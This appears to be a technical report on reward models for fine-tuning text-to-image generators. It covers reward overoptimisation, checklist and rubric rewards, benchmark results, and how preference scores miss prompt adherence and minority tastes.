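The HPSv3++ team fine-tuned Qwen-Image, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL with Flow-GRPO for 500 steps, once with HPSv3 as the reward model and once with HPSv3++. Every 100 steps, they tested each generator with GenEval, the automatic test of objects and their positions, and with CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Generator and reward | GenEval at start | Best GenEval (step) | GenEval at step 500 | CLIPScore, step 100 to 500 |
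|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, HPSv3 | 0.947 | 0.970 (500) | 0.970 | 0.280 to 0.276 |
| Qwen-Image, HPSv3++ | 0.947 | 0.976 (300) | 0.968 | 0.284 to 0.261 |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv3 | 0.870 | 0.893 (200) | 0.825 | 0.273 to 0.263 |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv3++ | 0.870 | 0.908 (400) | 0.903 | 0.271 to 0.246 |
| SDXL, HPSv3 | 0.869 | 0.871 (100) | 0.803 | 0.299 to 0.293 |
| SDXL, HPSv3++ | 0.869 | 0.873 (100) | 0.831 | 0.299 to 0.293 |

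FLUX.1-dev trained with HPSv3 as the reward is a clear case of overoptimisation. Its HPSv2 score rose at every test, from 0.277 to 0.329, and its aesthetic score rose from 6.0 to 6.5, but its GenEval score peaked at step 200 and then fell below its starting value. With HPSv3++ as the reward, GenEval stayed above 0.90 from step 300 onwards. The final GenEval gap of nearly 8 points between the two rewards is probably more than chance, even if the team made only one image for each of the 500 test prompts. On SDXL, GenEval fell with both rewards, and the gap of just under 3 points could be chance.

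However, training FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image with HPSv3++ lowered their CLIPScore much more than training with HPSv3 did. GenEval's prompts are short and mostly name a few objects, so a generator can do well on them while getting worse at other parts of longer prompts, such as style or mood. CLIPScore is a weak measure of quality, but the drop is a reason to check whether the generators follow ordinary prompts less closely. The HPSv3++ team's analysis highlights the gains and does not discuss this drop.

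Before training, Qwen-Image and SDXL have the same reported HPSv2 score (0.2883), aesthetic score (5.8850) and CLIPScore (0.2808). Two such different generators are unlikely to match to four decimal places on all three measures, so one set of values is probably a copying error. The SDXL values are more suspect because SDXL's aesthetic score appears to jump from 5.89 to 6.21 in the first 100 steps with both rewards, then hardly changes. SDXL's apparent early gains in aesthetic score and CLIPScore may therefore not be real, so the table starts the CLIPScore comparison at step 100.

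The GenEval values before training are also far higher than those published elsewhere. Wu and colleagues at ByteDance list 0.66 for FLUX.1-dev and 0.55 for SDXL, compared with 0.870 and 0.869 in this table. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium needed 5,600 steps of Flow-GRPO to reach 0.95, which Qwen-Image scores here before any fine-tuning. The HPSv3++ team may have used easier prompts or given partial credit for images that met only some requirements. If they used the same procedure throughout, the changes during training are still informative, but the values are not comparable with other papers' results.

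Twelve annotators compared images from the two fine-tuned versions of Qwen-Image on 100 prompts and preferred the one trained with HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time. The study did not include the original Qwen-Image, so it doesn't show whether either version improved on it.

The training settings probably contributed to this large margin. For Qwen-Image, the HPSv3++ team allowed each update to change the probability of a denoising step about ten times as much as for the other two generators. They write that such aggressive settings make both reward models more prone to reward hacking. With milder settings, closer to those of the original Flow-GRPO, HPSv3++ usually still scores slightly higher, but the visible difference shrinks. The 77.5% may therefore mainly reflect that HPSv3++ holds up better under aggressive training, and a developer who uses milder settings should expect a smaller benefit.

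### Does high reward variance rule out hacking?

ByteDance's RewardDance paper claims that large reward models resist reward hacking. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Seedream with reward models of 1 to 26 billion weights. Rewards from the 26B model varied widely until late in training, while those from the 1B and 2B models settled into a narrow range. The researchers take the high variance as proof that the generator still produces varied images rather than repeating a few high-scoring patterns.

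High variance is weak evidence for this, because of how they measured it. The variance covers a window of 1,000 training iterations and therefore many different prompts. It has two parts:

total variance = average variance within prompts + variance between the prompts' averages

A collapsed generator might make the same picture every time it is given the same prompt. If its picture for one prompt scores 0.9 and its picture for another scores 0.5, the standard deviation over both prompts is 0.2, even though there is no variety within either prompt. A larger reward model may just separate easy prompts from hard ones more clearly. The same numbers could also come from a generator that has found a trick that works on only half its prompts.

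Low variance doesn't prove hacking either. RewardDance's reward is the probability that a new image is better than a reference image, so it can't exceed 1. Its standard deviation can be as high as 0.5 when the average reward is 0.5, but no higher than 0.22 when the average is 0.95. The reference images come from the generator before fine-tuning, so if the generator improves enough to beat nearly all of them, the rewards approach 1 and their variance has to fall.

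The 2-billion-weight version of RewardDance gives rewards that vary more than those of a reward model of the same size with a scoring head. But the two variances are not comparable, because RewardDance produces a probability and the scoring head produces a score on an arbitrary scale.

A sharp fall in variance is still a useful warning. Wu and colleagues train the generator by following the slope of the reward, which is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the generator has little left to learn from once nearly all the rewards are close to 1. Variance may have fallen because the generator succeeded, lost variety or hacked the reward, and the only way to tell is to look at the images.

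The claim may well be right. Larger reward models reduced overoptimisation in language models, and human ratings of text-following rose with the size of RewardDance's reward model. But those ratings only measure whether the requested elements are present, so a generator could score well with near-identical or unnatural pictures. To test resistance to hacking, researchers could save the generator at regular intervals during training, make several images for each prompt, measure how much they differ and have people rate them.

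The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a check that needs fewer resources. Developers split the preference data in half and train a reward model on each half. They use the first model to fine-tune the generator and the second only for testing. If the first model's score keeps rising while the second's levels off, the generator is exploiting errors specific to the first model. This check misses errors that both models share, such as a bias toward saturated colours.

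### Arena's combined reward

Arena's researchers kept the preference score but added two rewards based on checklists and a veto for known tricks.

The first checklist measures how well an image follows the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro turned each of 10,000 training prompts into yes/no questions, 18 on average. For a colouring page with tiny skulls, the list includes "Are there skulls in the image?" and "Are the skulls tiny?". If the answer to the first of these is no, the second automatically counts as no. Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions for each new image, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers.

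A second checklist penalises unwanted additions, such as scenery behind a logo that should have a plain background. This penalty would be harmful on open prompts like "cat in red moccasins", where the generator has to invent the scene. A language model therefore sorted the prompts into strict, neutral and open, and the checklist counts only for the strict ones, which make up 31% of the total. On 400 prompts that two of the researchers also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs on strict versus not strict 89.5% of the time.

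The three rewards have different scales. If preference scores vary by 3 points and checklist scores by 0.1, simply adding them would make the checklists almost irrelevant. The Arena team therefore normalises each reward separately before adding them:

z = (reward − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

The researchers then examined 205 failures of a generator trained this way and found two recurring patterns. The generator added garbled text that nobody had asked for, and it drifted towards photographic realism even when the prompt named a different style, such as that of the children's book illustrator Elsa Beskow. Qwen3.6-27B checks for both during training. It checks for garbled text using only the new image, and for realism by comparing the new image with the original generator's image for the same prompt.

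When the check finds a trick that conflicts with the prompt, the program removes any positive preference reward:

z′ = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here v is 1 if the check finds a trick and 0 otherwise. Suppose an image with garbled text has a preference reward of 1.5 and a clean image has 0.8. The veto reduces the first reward to 0, so the clean image now scores higher. An image with a reward of −0.5 keeps that reward whether or not the check finds a trick. Passing the check never adds to the reward, so the generator has no incentive to learn to fool the check for its own sake.

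### What the combination achieved

The researchers trained one version of FLUX.2-dev without the veto and one with it, then averaged the two runs' changes to the generator's weights. The table shows win rates against the original generator. Every run that includes a preference reward uses Arena's reward model.

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
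| First checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference score and first checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both checklists, no veto | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Both checklists, with veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The checklists made the largest difference. Neither the preference score nor the first checklist improved the generator by itself, but the two together did. With the checklist alone, the pictures lost detail and the style specified in the prompt. A preference score can help prevent this kind of loss.

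The veto changed where the generator won and lost but did not raise the overall win rate. Clean text accounted for 9% of the wins with the veto and 3% without it, but clear losses rose from 204 to 234 out of 1,000. The two generators lost on largely different prompts, which may explain why their average did better than either. Averaging two saved versions from the run with the veto gave only 64.4% with Gemini as judge, though the difference from 66.0% is within the margin of error.

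How the program uses the check matters more than whether it has one. Adding the check's result as a fourth reward instead of using it as a veto lowered the win rate with Gemini as judge from 63.5% to 52.6%. With PickScore as the preference reward, the same change lowered it from 57.1% to 41.9%. Applying the second checklist to all prompts instead of only the strict ones lowered the win rate from 64.2% to 60.5%, but there was almost no difference with GPT-5.4 as judge. No ablation tests separate normalisation on its own, so its contribution is unknown.

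Human votes confirm the overall gain. On Arena's public leaderboard, FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1133 to 1202 after fine-tuning. This 69-point gain implies that voters would prefer the fine-tuned version to the original about 60% of the time, with a plausible range of about 57% to 62% given the published margins of error. The version without the veto was already rated 1190, and the remaining 12 points are less than the margin of error, so the votes don't show that the veto and the averaging helped. Ideogram 4, trained with checklists but no veto, gained about 20 points, which implies a 53% win rate.

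These ratings come from the same website as the votes and prompts used in training, so part of the gain may reflect the tastes of Arena's visitors. The final FLUX.2-dev had a lower win rate, 60.1%, on 791 prompts from MMRB2 with Gemini as judge, which suggests much of the improvement carries over to other prompts.

The veto covers only tricks that someone has already found. After each training run, people have to look through failures, describe the new problem and write another check, and further training may then lead the generator to a different flaw. The checks also depend on Qwen3.6-27B, the backbone of Arena's reward model. A flaw that Qwen3.6-27B can't detect could raise the preference score and pass both the checklists and the veto.

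The researchers acknowledge that no one checked the first checklist's questions by hand. They also trained on 512 × 512-pixel images made in 10 denoising steps, while users get 1024 × 1024 images made in about 50. The rewards therefore could not penalise flaws that appear only in the finer detail of the larger images.

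## Which aspects of image quality do preference scores miss?

Preference scores are weakest on whether an image shows everything the prompt asked for, and they average many people's tastes. A reward model can have both weaknesses even when it works as intended, because it predicts which of two images most people would choose, and people sometimes choose an image that doesn't match the prompt.

Preference scores can miss whether an image matches its prompt. For example, a prompt asks for a red cat sitting on a blue chair. Image A shows a beautifully lit cat on a bare floor, and image B is a dull picture with both the cat and the chair. If 65% of people pick A, a reward model that accurately predicts their preference has to score A higher, although only B matches the prompt. A furniture shop that used the model to choose a picture of the chair would get the one without it.

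*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* describes this by splitting the score into two parts:

r(image, prompt) = a(image) + m(image, prompt)

Here a is the image's average score over many prompts, and m is the remainder, which depends on how well the image suits this prompt. Suppose image A has a = 3 and m = −0.4, and image B has a = 1 and m = 1. Their total scores are 2.6 and 2, so the Bradley-Terry rule gives a 65% chance that a person prefers A. People's choices reveal only the totals, so a reward model can predict many of those choices from a alone.

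### Two prompts for one image

To test m separately, the researchers kept the image fixed and changed the prompt. The reward model scores each picture with a correct description and an incorrect one, and it passes if the correct description scores higher. Random guessing would pass 50% of the time. The table shows five of the eight tests.

| Model | Same things, different arrangement (Winoground) | Swapped attributes (SugarCrepe) | Spatial relations (CVBench) | Positions (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) | Average of eight tests |
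|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.4% | 71.9% | 53.5% | 48.9% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| ImageReward | 56.8% | 83.9% | 51.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 68.5% |
| PickScore | 54.6% | 64.9% | 51.7% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| HPSv2 | 54.2% | 67.0% | 48.9% | 50.0% | 56.2% | 66.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.9% | 72.1% | 79.1% | 85.9% | 62.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 83.4% | 95.7% | 89.2% | 97.0% | 70.5% | 89.4% |

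CLIP and the three older reward models are close to chance on everything here except swapped attributes. They do much better when the wrong description adds an object that isn't in the picture (ImageReward is right 96.1% of the time), so they detect which objects are present but not how they are arranged. HPSv3 is far better at positions but scores 79.9% on added objects, lower than any of the older models.

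The researchers conclude that preference training weakens abilities the backbone already had. The untrained model in the last row is 12.9 points ahead of HPSv3 on average. The researchers treat it as HPSv3's backbone, but Ma and colleagues say the backbone was the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of the gap may come from the difference between two generations of Qwen. A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing the same model before and after preference training. A Qwen3 model with 2 billion weights averaged 85.4% before the researchers trained it on ImageReward's preference pairs and 78.4% afterward.

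The test may still exaggerate the damage. Ordinary preference training compares images for the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every score for one prompt wouldn't change those comparisons, so training doesn't prevent such shifts. But when the test compares two prompts, a shift can give the wrong description the higher score, even if the reward model ranks the images for each prompt correctly.

The proposed remedy is to train on pairs of the same kind, which the researchers call CrossPairs. Because both scores belong to one image, its general appeal cancels out:

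(a + m₁) − (a + m₂) = m₁ − m₂

They made 37,444 such pairs from existing datasets, for instance by changing a count by one, reversing left and right, or swapping the colours of two objects. These pairs made up 24% of the training mix, and ImageReward's ordinary pairs made up the rest. Accuracy on ImageReward's test pairs stayed at 66.3%, while the average on the eight visual tests rose from 78.4% to 85.3%. Accuracy improved most on positions in WhatsUp, from 73.2% to 92.2%. On CVBench, it rose from 59.0% to 71.7% for counting but fell from 78.9% to 74.5% for spatial relations.

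Some of that gain comes from training on questions like those in the tests. Best-of-n selection is better evidence, because all the candidates share one prompt. With 50 candidates from the fast generator FLUX.1-schnell, the images the new reward model chose passed GenEval's checks 78.1% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the next-best reward model. On SD-Turbo, the figures were 64.5% and 62.4%. These gains are modest, but the new model has only 2 billion parameters and was compared with reward models including HPSv3.

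Simpler remedies did not work as well. Updating fewer weights prevented little of the loss in ability, and averaging the trained model with the original prevented none. Training the probability of "yes" instead of a scoring head prevented most of it but lowered preference accuracy by about 2 points. This supports RewardDance's way of scoring, at least for text-following.

### A checklist for long prompts

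*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how closely images follow their prompts, using yes/no questions written for each prompt. The benchmark contains 310 long, complicated prompts selected from those Arena visitors submitted in early 2026. They average about 430 words and 30 questions each.

Gemini 3 Pro writes the questions, as it does for Arena's combined reward. For "A red cat sitting on a blue chair", the list is:

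- Is there a cat?
- Is the cat red?
- Is there a chair?
- Is the chair blue?
- Is the cat sitting on the chair?

Questions about a missing object automatically count as no, so image A from the earlier example scores 2 out of 5, or 40%, and image B scores 100%. Without this rule, A might get a point for the colour of the missing chair because it contains a blue rug.

Among 11 closed generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored highest on the checklist, at 85.5%, and Ideogram 3 scored lowest, at 52.3%. Ban and colleagues call a generator's Arena rank a weak proxy for how well it follows text prompts. Recraft V4, for example, ranked 29th on Arena but fourth of the 11 on the checklist, while HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked 15th on Arena but tenth on the checklist.

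The two rankings of the 11 generators mostly agree, with a few large exceptions. Their Spearman correlation is 0.64, so "weak" slightly understates the relationship. Recraft and Hunyuan alone account for 61 of the 80 points in the sum of squared rank differences. The exceptions don't prove that voters care more about beauty than accuracy, because Arena's ratings come from a much wider range of prompts.

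The researchers fine-tuned two generators with each of PickScore, HPSv3 and ImageReward, but did not test how well these reward models measure text-following. The table shows the generators' checklist scores after fine-tuning.

| Training reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| PickScore | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| HPSv3 | 28.1% | 46.8% |
| ImageReward | 33.1% | 42.5% |
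| PickScore and checklist | 40.5% | 52.9% |

No single preference score raised text-following by more than 2.5 points. HPSv3 lowered it on one generator but raised it slightly on the other. Adding the checklist to PickScore brought much larger gains, but the checklist had an advantage because Gemini 3 Pro wrote both the training and test questions. People also favored the result, though less strongly. They preferred the Stable Diffusion version trained with PickScore and the checklist to the original in 55.9% of comparisons, and to the version trained with HPSv3 in 63.0%.

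### Learning the rules from preferences

A list of requirements doesn't show which faults people mind most. AutoRubric-T2I, the rubric method that Kao and colleagues tested on MMRB2, learns this from its 256 preference pairs. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people might have preferred the chosen image in each pair and turns the explanations into general rules. If p is the estimated probability that an image satisfies a rule, the weighted sum is:

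score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₂₀p₂₀

For example, if the rule for correct anatomy has a weight of 2 and the rule for the correct number of objects has a weight of 3, an image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 scores 2.7, and one with 0.6 and 0.8 scores 3.6. The second image scores 0.9 higher because it gains 1.5 on the number of objects and loses 0.6 on anatomy. A developer can see this breakdown, which a single score doesn't provide.

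To find the weights, the program minimises the Bradley-Terry penalty on the 256 pairs plus a second penalty:

λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The second penalty drives the weights of redundant rules to zero. The program keeps the 20 rules with the largest positive weights, finds pairs that those rules still rank wrongly, and has Gemini write new rules for 16 of those pairs. It repeats this for ten rounds, which takes two to four hours on four GPUs.

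The number of pairs is only about 0.02% of the number in HPDv3, though an existing reward model helped to choose them. The rules also work as a training reward. When Kao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv3 as the reward, the model's score on the short prompts of UniGenBench++, a test of how well images follow their prompts, fell from 61.0 to 58.8. With rules learned from HPDv3, it rose to 62.7. On another test, TIIF, the score rose from 65.3 to 68.8 with HPSv3 and to 71.6 with the rules.

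The rules' main drawback is the computation they need. Each image takes 20 evaluations, about 21 times the computation of one score from a vision-language reward model, so a training run with 40,000 images needs 800,000 evaluations. The rules are also less accurate than HPSv3 on test pairs from HPSv3's own dataset, HPDv3. They reached 70.0% with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, while HPSv3 reached 74.0%.

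Learned rules don't remove the conflict between preference and correctness, because the weights still come from people's choices. If annotators overlook missing chairs, the rule about missing objects will get a low weight. Kao and colleagues warn that the right weights may differ for unusual prompts, such as those with a lot of lettering or a strong style, and suggest refitting them on a small sample of such prompts.

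### What checklists miss

Checklists can also miss a drop in image quality when the requested objects are still present, as the fine-tuning results from *Arena-T2I Hard* show. After training with ImageReward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 33.1% on the checklist, almost the same as the original model's 32.8%. But people preferred the version trained with PickScore and the checklist to the ImageReward version 95.5% of the time, and to the original only 55.9% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, these figures imply that people would choose the original over the ImageReward version about 94% of the time.

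Questions about beauty might close this gap, so Ban and colleagues also replaced PickScore with a second checklist on lighting, composition and similar qualities. The resulting generator won 48.3% of comparisons with the PickScore version, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 prompts. The experiment doesn't show that PickScore is better, but it does show that a small CLIP-based score can work about as well as the checklist with roughly a tenth of the computing.

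The judges that answer the questions also make mistakes. One person labelled 1,810 questions about 100 images, and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with 93.0% of the answers, compared with about 72% for a judge that always answered "yes". Qwen3-VL-32B, which HPSv3++ used to filter its preference pairs, recognised only 49% of the unmet requirements. That makes it of little use for judging a strong generator, whose images have few faults.

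The scores also depend on which model writes the questions. When GPT-5.4 wrote them instead of Gemini 3 Pro, the ranking of the 11 generators hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98, but for single prompts the average correlation between the two sets of scores was only about 0.68. RL fine-tuning compares images for one prompt at a time, so it depends on the less stable per-prompt scores.

### Exact tasks

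Some prompts have an answer that anyone can check, so an attractive picture can still be wrong. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 such prompts, including one for 23 dice that add up to 131 and one for a compass needle that points at the setting sun. Nano Banana Pro met every requirement in only 23.9% of the tasks, and GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst in 14.9%. GPT-4.1 nevertheless gave GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst the higher aesthetic rating, 5.51 out of 10 compared with 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro.

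The language model GPT-6 Astra, which drew by writing code, met every requirement in 40.5% of the tasks but had an aesthetic rating of only 4.61. GenOlympiad scores correlate strongly with human arena ratings across the full range of image generators, probably because weak generators do badly on both correctness and attractiveness. Among the leading generators, attractiveness is a poor guide to whether an image meets requirements such as dice that add up correctly.

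Vision-language judges also do poorly on these tasks. On 117 hard questions, a judge's direct answers agreed with people's only 68.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the judge first marked the relevant objects with boxes or lines and a program then did the counting or measuring. But the full procedure takes about 60 model calls per image, three times as many as AutoRubric-T2I.

### Plain pictures

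Preference scores can miss that the user wants a plain picture. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* reports that HPSv3 tends to favour photorealistic, conventionally attractive faces whatever the prompt says. In one example, the prompt asked for a flat vector logo on a white background, but a generator fine-tuned with HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background. Kao and colleagues give a similar example, in which the prompt asked only for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps of training with HPSv3, the generator added a person, and the image still received a high score.

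HPDv3 may have encouraged this bias, since photographs represent the upper end of its quality scale. Benchmark scores also provide some evidence of the bias. On UniGenBench++, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv3 lowered the style score from 87.6 to 81.2 on short prompts and from 91.7 to 82.7 on long ones. Training with PickScore lowered it by 2.8 and 5.0 points, respectively. On TIIF, however, HPSv3 raised the style score on short prompts and lowered it on long ones.

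These results show what happens to a generator when small biases accumulate during training. They don't measure how often HPSv3 ranks a plain image that matches the prompt below a polished one that doesn't. Researchers could find out by collecting prompts for flat logos, children's drawings or deliberately ugly pictures, and asking the people who wrote the prompts to choose between the two kinds of image.

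### Whose taste is the average?

An average can hide strong disagreement. If 60% of people like muted colours, 40% like vivid ones, and everyone picks their favourite 90% of the time, muted images win 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58% of comparisons, and the score gap is 0.32. The gap would be the same if everyone slightly preferred muted colours and chose them 58% of the time. A single score therefore can't show that, in the first case, a large minority strongly dislikes the winner.

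RL fine-tuning can turn this slight majority preference into nearly uniform output. If training with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, a score gap of 0.32 and a penalty weight of 0.1 multiply the odds of a muted image by exp(3.2), or about 25. A generator that initially produced equal numbers of muted and vivid images would then produce 96% muted ones. The 40% of users who prefer vivid colours would rarely get them, even though the reward model had predicted the average choice perfectly.

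The outcome therefore depends on who made the choices. Most of HPDv3's annotators were 40 or younger, while Arena's votes come from people who choose to visit a site for comparing AI models. Older people, or people from countries with few annotators, may have different tastes, but one overall accuracy figure can't show how well the score predicts their choices. Developers would have to report accuracy for each group.

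If the groups differ, developers could train a separate score for each, as researchers have already done for individual Pick-a-Pic users. Learned rules might make this easier, because a developer could keep the same 20 rules and fit only their weights to a few hundred choices from each group. Comparing the weights would also show what the groups disagree about.
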